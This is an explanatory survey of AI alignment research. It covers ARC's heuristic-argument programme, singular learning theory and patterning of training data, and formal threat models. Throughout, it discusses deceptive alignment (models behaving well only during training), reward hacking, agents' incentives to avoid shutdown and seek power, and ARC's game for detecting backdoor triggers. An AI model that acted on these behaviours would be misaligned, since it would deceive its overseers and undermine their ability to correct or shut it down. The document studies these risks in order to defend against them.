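David Matolcsi worked as a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. He set out the obstacles in a series of essays published in 2025. The first is that ARC would need a formal language for heuristic arguments in which to write its explanations. Mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time, but nobody has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. Matolcsi thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement, and that ARC has not got far with it. ARC has put the general language aside to concentrate on neural networks, which avoids part of this objection. Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle, though he finds it somewhat plausible.

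He worries most about what should stay unexplained. Given "Barack", a language model will probably continue with "Obama". The full reason involves American political history, which is not in the network, so the explanation has to include this pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But if ARC accepts brute facts too easily, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to". A deceptive model would fit that description during testing, so the explanation would miss the deception.

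An explanation could also contain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that connects the two facts is better than one that lists them separately. A search for the best explanation might therefore use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned, before it reaches anything related to deception. Matolcsi knew of no good way to direct the search towards the parts that matter.

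In the discussion that followed, an ARC researcher at first hoped that a good theory of heuristic arguments for networks would be useful even without an answer to the problem of brute facts. After more thought, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model learns from real-world data and so ARC can't avoid the problem for long.

Christiano replied in 2026, after his return to ARC. He says ARC used to think it might have to accept some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was dangerous because ARC would have had no clear reason to reject "the model tells the truth" as another brute fact. ARC now believes that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately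 than by playing out many games. Only facts about unknown data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", would remain unexplained.

ARC would separate the two by preferring the simplest facts about the data that can account for the model's performance. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Under this preference, ARC would not treat that claim as a basic truth about the world.

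Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which parts of a model's behaviour to explain first. A model with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of roughly the same size, which should help answer typical questions about it. Countless small details with no particular structure would remain, but the estimator could work those out when a question required them.

These replies make the plan clearer and would solve much of Matolcsi's problem if ARC's conjectures are true, but they also make the plan depend more on those conjectures. Christiano accepts that the changes make the plan look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail to explain networks even in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter, which involve no brute facts about the outside world. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough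 to the work to respond in detail.

Another of Matolcsi's objections remains largely unanswered. People often explain events by what somebody wants. For example, we expect a shop to have food on its shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there. An explanation of an AI's success might similarly assume that another AI it built is competent and wants the same result. The explanation would then take for granted what a safety researcher needs to check. Christiano agrees, and says ARC's methods would not guarantee that an aligned AI builds aligned successors. ARC would offer AIs that do this research the same techniques it offers human researchers.

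### Christiano's two bets

The first of Christiano's two bets is that every computation has a good explanation. His evidence is the record of mathematics and physics, where people have nearly always eventually understood surprising patterns, such as simulated billiard balls that keep drifting to one side of the table or a search program that succeeds far more often than expected. The wide-network results are consistent with this bet, though random networks contain few surprises to explain.

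The second and riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained surprising facts by hand. He hopes the same holds for gradient descent, so that a training process able to find a behaviour could also find its explanation. Nothing ARC has published tests this on a deep trained network. The early language-model experiments are not encouraging, because a cleverer form of sampling beat the methods based on structure.

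Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time is close to what others there have said. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues usually put the chance of success at 10 to 20%, which he considered much too high. But he thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful, less principled technique along the way.

In August 2026, Christiano estimated that a failure could show within 6 to 12 months, which would be between February and August 2027. Several of the forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher fall in the same period. If those forecasts are right, ARC may learn that its approach has failed at about the time AI could start looking for a replacement.

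## Developmental interpretability: how structure forms during training

ARC began with random networks, but researchers in developmental interpretability start with trained ones and study how their structure formed in stages during training. Biologists similarly learn about an adult animal by watching the embryo grow. Most of this work comes from Timaeus, now part of Resolution, and is based on singular learning theory, which researchers have already applied to language models with billions of weights. But the theory describes an ideal learner, and nobody has proved that real training resembles one closely enough for the theory to apply.

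### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, is about Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of a network's weights rather than choosing one. The initial distribution is the prior. Each training example shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well, and the updated distribution is the posterior.

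Classical statistics mostly deals with "regular" models, in which every change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that some parameter changes leave the predictions the same. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. The best parameter settings therefore form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points, and the classical formulas fail.

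Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this freedom by how much room there is around the trained weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (Sometimes there is a logarithmic factor as well.)

If a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2, because w⁴ is much flatter near zero. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

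In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be far smaller. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the two weights together give a λ of only 1/2. λ can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance ε halves. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that its weights don't have to be very precise.

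### How more data changes the preferred solution

A Bayesian learner prefers solutions with low loss and low λ, and the balance between the two depends on how much data it has seen. Theorists express this with the free energy F of a solution, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight around it. Up to smaller terms,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss. The first term is there because n examples multiply the weight of a solution by e^(−nL). The second reflects the room around it. After n examples the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, and the volume of settings within that range is roughly (1/n)^λ.

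Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is larger by 10. B has the lower free energy only when 0.01n is more than 10 log n, which happens once n passes about 9,100. The switch is abrupt. At 9,000 examples the formula favours A by about 3 to 1, and at 10,000 it favours B by about 2,700 to 1. Smaller terms in the formula can shift this point. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a different prior can delay such a transition or remove it.

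If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is favored regardless of the amount of data. This case matters most for safety because an honest model and one that behaves well only during training could have identical training losses, and the theory does not imply that the honest model has the lower λ.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights w* and let them wander, using small steps of gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back towards w*. If the loss rises a lot as the weights wander, the data constrain them tightly and λ is high. The estimate is

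λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n.

For the one-weight examples, ignoring the pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the λ values of 1/2 and 1/4. With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 would mean a λ of about 72.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose true λ can be calculated. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The researchers had no true value to compare with for ResNet18, an image classifier. But when they used a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, λ fell and test accuracy rose, even though most runs reached zero training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise presents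 λ as a way to distinguish models with similar training losses.

According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull must be weak enough for the sampler to cover the valley around the trained weights but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls the pull ad hoc and says that the sampler needs many passes through the data to converge. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent results even for large models. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a sampler has converged when nobody knows the true value. Exact values are known for only a few families of models.

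The most serious problem appeared in November 2026 in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun), which studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little else.

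Ji and colleagues then sampled only where the predictions stayed almost the same. There the loss was very nearly quadratic, and the correction for non-quadratic terms was typically 0.03% of the estimate. Directions in which the loss grows like w⁴, which are the reason singular models have a special theory, barely mattered. The number of constrained directions also kept growing as the team measured more finely, so the measurements didn't give a single λ. The study covers individual components of one model on one artificial task and doesn't affect the mathematics of λ, but it raises doubts about what earlier estimates for large language models were measuring.

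### Stages in small networks

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

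| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look back at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

An attention head is one of several units of attention in a layer. Induction heads work with previous-token heads to continue repeated text. For example, if a rare name has already appeared once, they help the model complete it the second time.

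The team also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer would want to know about a change like this, but the training loss does not reveal it.

The evidence for stages is good but incomplete. Other training runs went through similar stages, and in the regression model simpler measures of curvature missed the boundaries that λ showed. However, the team could find nothing that matched the last stage in each model. They also chose which changes to look for, so some of the matches may be due to chance.

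Timaeus later refined the method by estimating λ for each attention head separately and on different kinds of data. In the 3-million-parameter model, the heads gradually took on distinct roles, such as continuing repeated text or matching brackets, and some specialised in code or in ordinary language. Timaeus also studied regression transformers that first learn a general method and later replace it by memorising their training tasks. A possible explanation from the free energy formula is that memorising fits the training tasks better but has a higher λ, so the model switches to it only later in training. With enough different tasks, memorising becomes too complex for the model to switch at all.

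Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could get, and proved a version of the free energy formula. They then trained an agent to move a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left at random. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and later learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell in sudden steps, and λ rose at the same times.

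If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have had a simple policy that earned some reward by going to the wrong place. This is a small example of the unintended goals that agent foundations researchers had described abstractly. The experiment also shows that λ measures more than the complexity of behaviour, because in the final stage λ kept falling in every run although the mouse's policy hardly changed.

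### Susceptibilities and data attribution

Two models can have the same λ and work quite differently. To get more detail, researchers use susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for the same 3-million-parameter model. A susceptibility estimates how some measured property φ of a network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one example. The name comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to, say, a magnetic field. For an example x,

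χₓ(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. Suppose that the sampled settings which do unusually badly on x also tend to have a high φ. Adding more of x would make those settings less likely and so lower φ, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Researchers can get this estimate for every training example without retraining the network.

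If φ measures how much the loss rises when a single attention head varies, the susceptibilities show which data that head is sensitive to. In *Structural Inference*, heads with known functions separated into the right groups. Later work on a 14-million-parameter model found clusters of susceptibilities, and half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a 70-million-parameter model. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods have little in common. But *Structural Inference* names the quality of the sampling as its main limitation, and the same sampler strayed too far in Pythia-1B.

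If φ is instead the loss on a test question, the calculation estimates which training examples influenced the answer, a task called data attribution. Standard methods approximate the curvature of the loss, while this one, the Bayesian influence function, uses the sampled covariances.

### Patterning

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) runs the calculation backwards. Susceptibilities give dμ = χ dh, up to a constant, where dh is a small change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the properties of interest. For a desired dμ, one can solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it, dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is a generalised inverse of the matrix χ. Patterning tries to choose the structure and find data that will produce it, whereas interpretability researchers try to work out what structure the data have produced.

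In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely linked to induction heads. They then retrained the 3-million-parameter model, weighting those tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At four times the usual weight, they formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can find the relevant data automatically. The failure at zero weight is unsurprising, since a model wouldn't be expected to learn to continue repeated text if training ignores most of the repetition.

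In the second experiment, a transformer had to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest. A network could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. Of 100 networks trained on the original data, most learned to count, and the average accuracy on the missing sequences was 31%.

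Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that affected λ differently for the two methods. One type was correctly nested sequences followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Both methods reject these, so they give no direct information about which method is right. Yet when the researchers added more of them, all 100 new networks learned to count, and accuracy on the missing sequences fell to 0.4%. Adding a second type raised that accuracy to 50%.

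Wang and Murfet meant the second intervention to make counting more complex by raising its λ, but λ fell for both methods, and much more for nesting. They suggest that the changes were too big for a formula that assumes tiny ones. The theory helped them find data that pushed training in the right direction, but not for the reason it predicted.

This result matters for alignment because developers may have no training examples on which models with good and bad intentions behave differently. If data on which both kinds of model behave identically can still influence which kind emerges, developers might be able to use it to favor good intentions. But Wang and Murfet had to measure networks of both kinds to find such data, and a developer worried about deception may not have a deceptive model to compare with an honest one. Researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive, but it may work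 differently from one that learned to deceive by itself.

### A larger test on a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Many reward models give high scores to long or elaborately formatted responses even when the content is wrong.

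The team measured this bias with RM-Bench, which compares correct and incorrect responses. In Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more elaborately formatted. In Hard comparisons, the correct response is plainer, and in Normal ones the styles match. The researchers calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected performance on the three groups, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. They tried a simple target based on the three groups and a finer one that also separated topics such as mathematics, chat and safety. They used a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, as a check.

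| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the model relied less on style but became no better at judging content, because its accuracy rose on Hard comparisons and fell by the same amount on Easy ones. It also became much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Its accuracy on the Easy version of these comparisons fell by 44 points.

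The researchers then used the weights to find the cause of the drop. The weights had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. When the researchers restored those pairs to their normal weight, the drop shrank to 13 points and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. This is probably the study's most practically useful part, since a developer could use the same method to trace other faults to particular training data.

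Cheaper or simpler methods match or exceed patterning's accuracy. A technique that suppresses formatting features while the model runs, without retraining, has improved Hard accuracy by up to 13 points on another reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million pairs reached 93.5% on Hard comparisons. Patterning needs no new data, but calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Developers can reuse the resulting weights within a family of models. The same weights improved Hard accuracy by 16 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and by almost 14 in a 27-billion-parameter model, but by only 3 in a model from a different family.

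The team also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test.

### From training data to generalisation

Timaeus hopes to achieve alignment by understanding how training data shape the loss landscape, how the landscape shapes the structure that forms inside a network, and how that structure determines the way the network generalises. If researchers understood each step, they could choose data that lead to the behaviour they want.

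The first link holds by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. Predicting how a change in the data will alter the landscape is much harder, as the second bracket intervention showed.

Evidence for the second link is mostly correlational, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal connection remains to be established. Ji and colleagues tested the link in Pythia-1B by switching off components one at a time to see how much each mattered for matching brackets. Changes in a component's importance during training tracked changes in the curvature of its loss, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same (0.50) when they compared each component's curvature with the importance of the median component, so much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Other measures they tried were more specific to each component. At the end of training,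 an estimate of λ ranked the components by importance fairly well on artificial brackets (a correlation of 0.64) but poorly on brackets in natural text (0.16).

The third link is clearest in the bracket networks, where counting and nesting give opposite answers on the missing sequences. The reward model work is the largest practical success, but it does not test the middle of the chain, because the team went directly from the data to benchmark scores and never identified the internal structure responsible for the bias.

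### Gradient descent and Bayesian learning

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and may never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would prefer. The formula also counts independent examples, whereas a developer may train on the same data several times. Wang and Murfet accept that the formula's connection to gradient descent is a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues call it an open problem.

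One reply is that both processes depend on the same loss landscape, so they should have a lot in common. In small autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it), earlier researchers saw both gradient descent and Bayesian learning jump between solutions. The patterning experiments used ordinary training methods, and most of the interventions pushed the networks in the intended direction. This evidence is enough to justify using the theory to suggest experiments, but not to justify trusting a prediction that a model is safe in situations nobody can test.

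Some of the observed stages also fit the theory badly. In a typical Bayesian transition, the loss falls and λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in both of their models where λ fell instead. A fall in λ lowers the free energy if the loss stays the same, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

### Gradual change

Developmental interpretability began with the idea that much of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions. These would be especially important for safety because they would give developers less time to react than gradual changes do. However, Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually, and Pythia-1B learned to match brackets slowly and only partially. The stage boundaries in the small models were also pauses in the λ curve, which are weaker evidence of sudden transitions than jumps would be. A dangerous ability could develop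 without any pause, or in a part of the network too small to affect λ for the whole model.

Defenders can reply that their newer tools don't depend on sudden transitions, because researchers can calculate susceptibilities for a single trained network whether its abilities appeared in an hour or over a month. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of the original hope that developers could use λ as a simple alarm during training.

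### Use on frontier models

Nobody has yet shown that singular learning theory makes a frontier model safer. In its plans for 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It was working with the UK AI Security Institute to study whether a model had memorised the answers to a test and how far someone could compress a model in order to steal it. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described their work on the 9-billion-parameter reward model as the first use of patterning beyond small models and artificial tasks. They started from Gemma 2, which dates from 2024.

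But progress has been quick, with only eight months between the first patterning paper and the reward model study. If weights calculated on a small model also work on larger ones, a company could try the method on its own models fairly cheaply. Patterning is among the theories in this field closest to producing a near-term result, because developers can already use it to work out how to change their training data.

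Style bias is unusually easy to target because a benchmark can vary the style of a response while keeping its content the same. Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend) to be harder to separate from real quality. Patterning can only correct faults that developers know how to measure. Nobody has a reliable measure of hidden goals, so patterning cannot correct them until scalable oversight or another method provides one.

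## Formal models of particular failures

Some theorists study faults that patterning cannot yet target, such as a model that behaves well only during training. They describe each fault mathematically, then try to prove when it can happen or when someone could detect it.

### What a formal threat model contains

A formal threat model is a mathematical statement of one way a system could fail. It has five parts:

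- an actor, which may be a person, a trained model or the training process itself;
- the actor's abilities, such as which behaviours it can choose from and how much it can compute;
- assumptions about training, for example that it finds the best possible behaviour;
- the harm, defined precisely enough to check;
- a claim, with a proof, about when the harm can occur or when a defence works.

Demski and Garrabrant's example of a program that should print only 1s has this form, except that it makes no assumption about training. This is partly why its conclusion about testing is so pessimistic.

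Informal scenarios are less exact than formal models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view of how advanced AI could cause severe harm. It defines an AI as misaligned if the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. One example is a model that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that hold up to human scrutiny. Misalignment includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. This description is enough to plan some defences, such as monitoring the model as if it were an untrusted employee, but not to calculate how many tests would reveal the problem.

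In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger describes work at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately create misaligned models, called "model organisms", to study how the misalignment arises and try to remove it. Such an experiment can show that a failure is possible in a real network. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, but a real network may not meet them.

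Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they mostly choose methods that developers can easily add to current training. They doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. On this schedule, a formal threat model would be useful only if it gave developers a reason to train or test their systems differently.

### A proxy that ranks two policies backwards

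Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train models on a proxy reward. Reward hacking happens when a model does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. Two reward functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

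J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner assigns each clean room a value of 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second. If training moves the robot from the second policy to the first, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1, but the owner no longer has a clean room.

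One way to prevent this is to restrict the proxy. Suppose it assigns a reward of a to the attic, b to the bedroom and k to the kitchen. The first policy then gets a and the second gets b + k, so the proxy avoids reversing their order exactly when b + k ≥ a. For example, if the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, the two policies tie. This proxy also never reverses the owner's ranking of any other two sets of rooms.

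The owner could instead restrict the robot. Suppose the proxy still rewards only cleaning the attic, but the robot cannot clean both other rooms while skipping the attic. Then every policy that earns the proxy reward cleans at least one room, and every policy that doesn't earn it cleans at most one, so no reversal is possible. Under either restriction, however, the robot can get the highest possible proxy score and leave the kitchen dirty, because an unhackable proxy guarantees only that a higher proxy score never means a lower true reward.

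Both restrictions fail if the robot can also act at random. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans each of those rooms with probability 0.9 scores 1.8 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy again ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies for a true reward that distinguishes between policies are those that rank all policies exactly as it does and those that treat all policies as equal. This is because total reward is a weighted sum,

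J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s and F(s,a) measures how often the policy takes that action there, with less weight on later times. If two rewards weight actions differently, some small change in the policy will raise one total and lower the other. For example, suppose a robot cleans each room half the time. If it cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1.

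Considering only a finite list of policies helps, because for any such list with at least two policies that really behave differently, some useful proxy is unhackable without copying the true ranking. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. A hackable proxy may also cause no trouble in practice. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

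Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before releasing it. A careful developer would probably do this anyway. The theorem is more useful for ruling out the plan of rewarding only a narrow task because human values are hard to describe. The narrow reward will almost always be hackable relative to those broader values.

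### How hard to optimise a proxy

Later researchers have looked for definitions that ignore harmless reversals. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, which for a chatbot might be the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what developers want to know: whether further training would make the model worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition to prove that its method of correcting a proxy prevents hacking.

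In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how optimising a proxy reward more strongly affects the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and paired each true reward with proxies that resembled it to different degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

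Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction usually raises both at first. But once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along the surface, and some of the moves that still raise the proxy reward lower the true reward.

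This suggests that a developer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can stop training before a step that might lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this keeps the true reward from falling, although a cautious bound on the angle may mean stopping too early.

Few developers could apply the rule, because nobody knows the angle between a chatbot's reward model and what people want. The researchers knew the angle in their artificial environments because they chose both rewards. In practice, developers can measure quality separately during training and stop when it falls. Karwowski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which language models showed the same rise and fall, but less sharply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Both findings are reasons to limit optimisation and improve the reward model, though a developer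 could reach the same conclusion from the language-model experiment alone.

### Goals that favour keeping options open

Safety researchers have long argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both make most goals easier to achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea, known as instrumental convergence, into theorems about agents that always act optimally in a world with finitely many states.

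Suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or stay on and choose between two permanent states, A and B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to "off", A and B, and switching off is best only in the two where "off" gets 3. If the agent could choose among 999 permanent states by staying on, and every reward were different, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

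Turner and colleagues measure how much a state s lets the agent achieve with

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. E is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The state from which the agent chooses between A and B has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can pick the larger of two random rewards.

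The main theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's scoring system.

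Turner and colleagues' proof covers avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### The dispute over trained systems

Developers do not pick reward functions at random. In the three-state example, a developer who wants the agent to switch off can give "off" the highest reward, and an optimal agent will switch off. The theorem does not make this harder. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that rewards without dangerous incentives may be hard to find.

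Another objection is that the theorems concern optimal policies, while a trained network is rarely optimal at anything complicated and may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner and colleagues assume in a footnote that reward describes a trained agent's goals reasonably well, which they consider roughly true in some cases, such as chess, and false in others. Alexander Turner later agreed with a critic that studying optimal policies had been misguided, though he still thought the theorems were somewhat informative about systems that plan using their own internal goals.

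*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It shows that similar results hold for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing the goal can redirect the system from one outcome to another. An agent that accepts any sufficiently good outcome can therefore also tend to seek power. This answers much of the objection about optimality, but the result still depends on counting possible goals, and training may produce some goals far more often than others.

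Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall short of what the case for existential risk needs. He separates three claims:

- some things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve many different goals;
- many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things;
- they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because an agent can have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still, and he finds no successful argument for it, formal or informal.

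Thorstad also doubts that capable models would badly misunderstand their instructions. When he told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o only had to describe its behaviour. It also doesn't address the danger Shah and colleagues describe, in which a model understands that its developer would object. But Thorstad's three-way distinction is sound, and the theorems by themselves support little beyond the first claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises the question differently and finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence, but thinks it might have limited predictive use.

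Like the older informal argument, the theorems give developers a reason to test whether models resist shutdown even when nobody has trained them to. They do not show which rewards are dangerous or how likely a particular model is to resist. They have probably done more to clarify the debate than to change how anyone trains a model.

### Backdoors and when a defender can find them

ARC's formal study of backdoors is closer to the problem of deception. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and almost normally otherwise. A deceptively aligned model would be similar, with some sign that training is over as its trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection as a game:

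1. An attacker chooses an original model and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that behaves differently on the trigger and on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must work out which.

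The defender has a full description of the model. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could take any two models that nearly always agree and choose an input on which they differ. Nothing would then distinguish the original model from the other.

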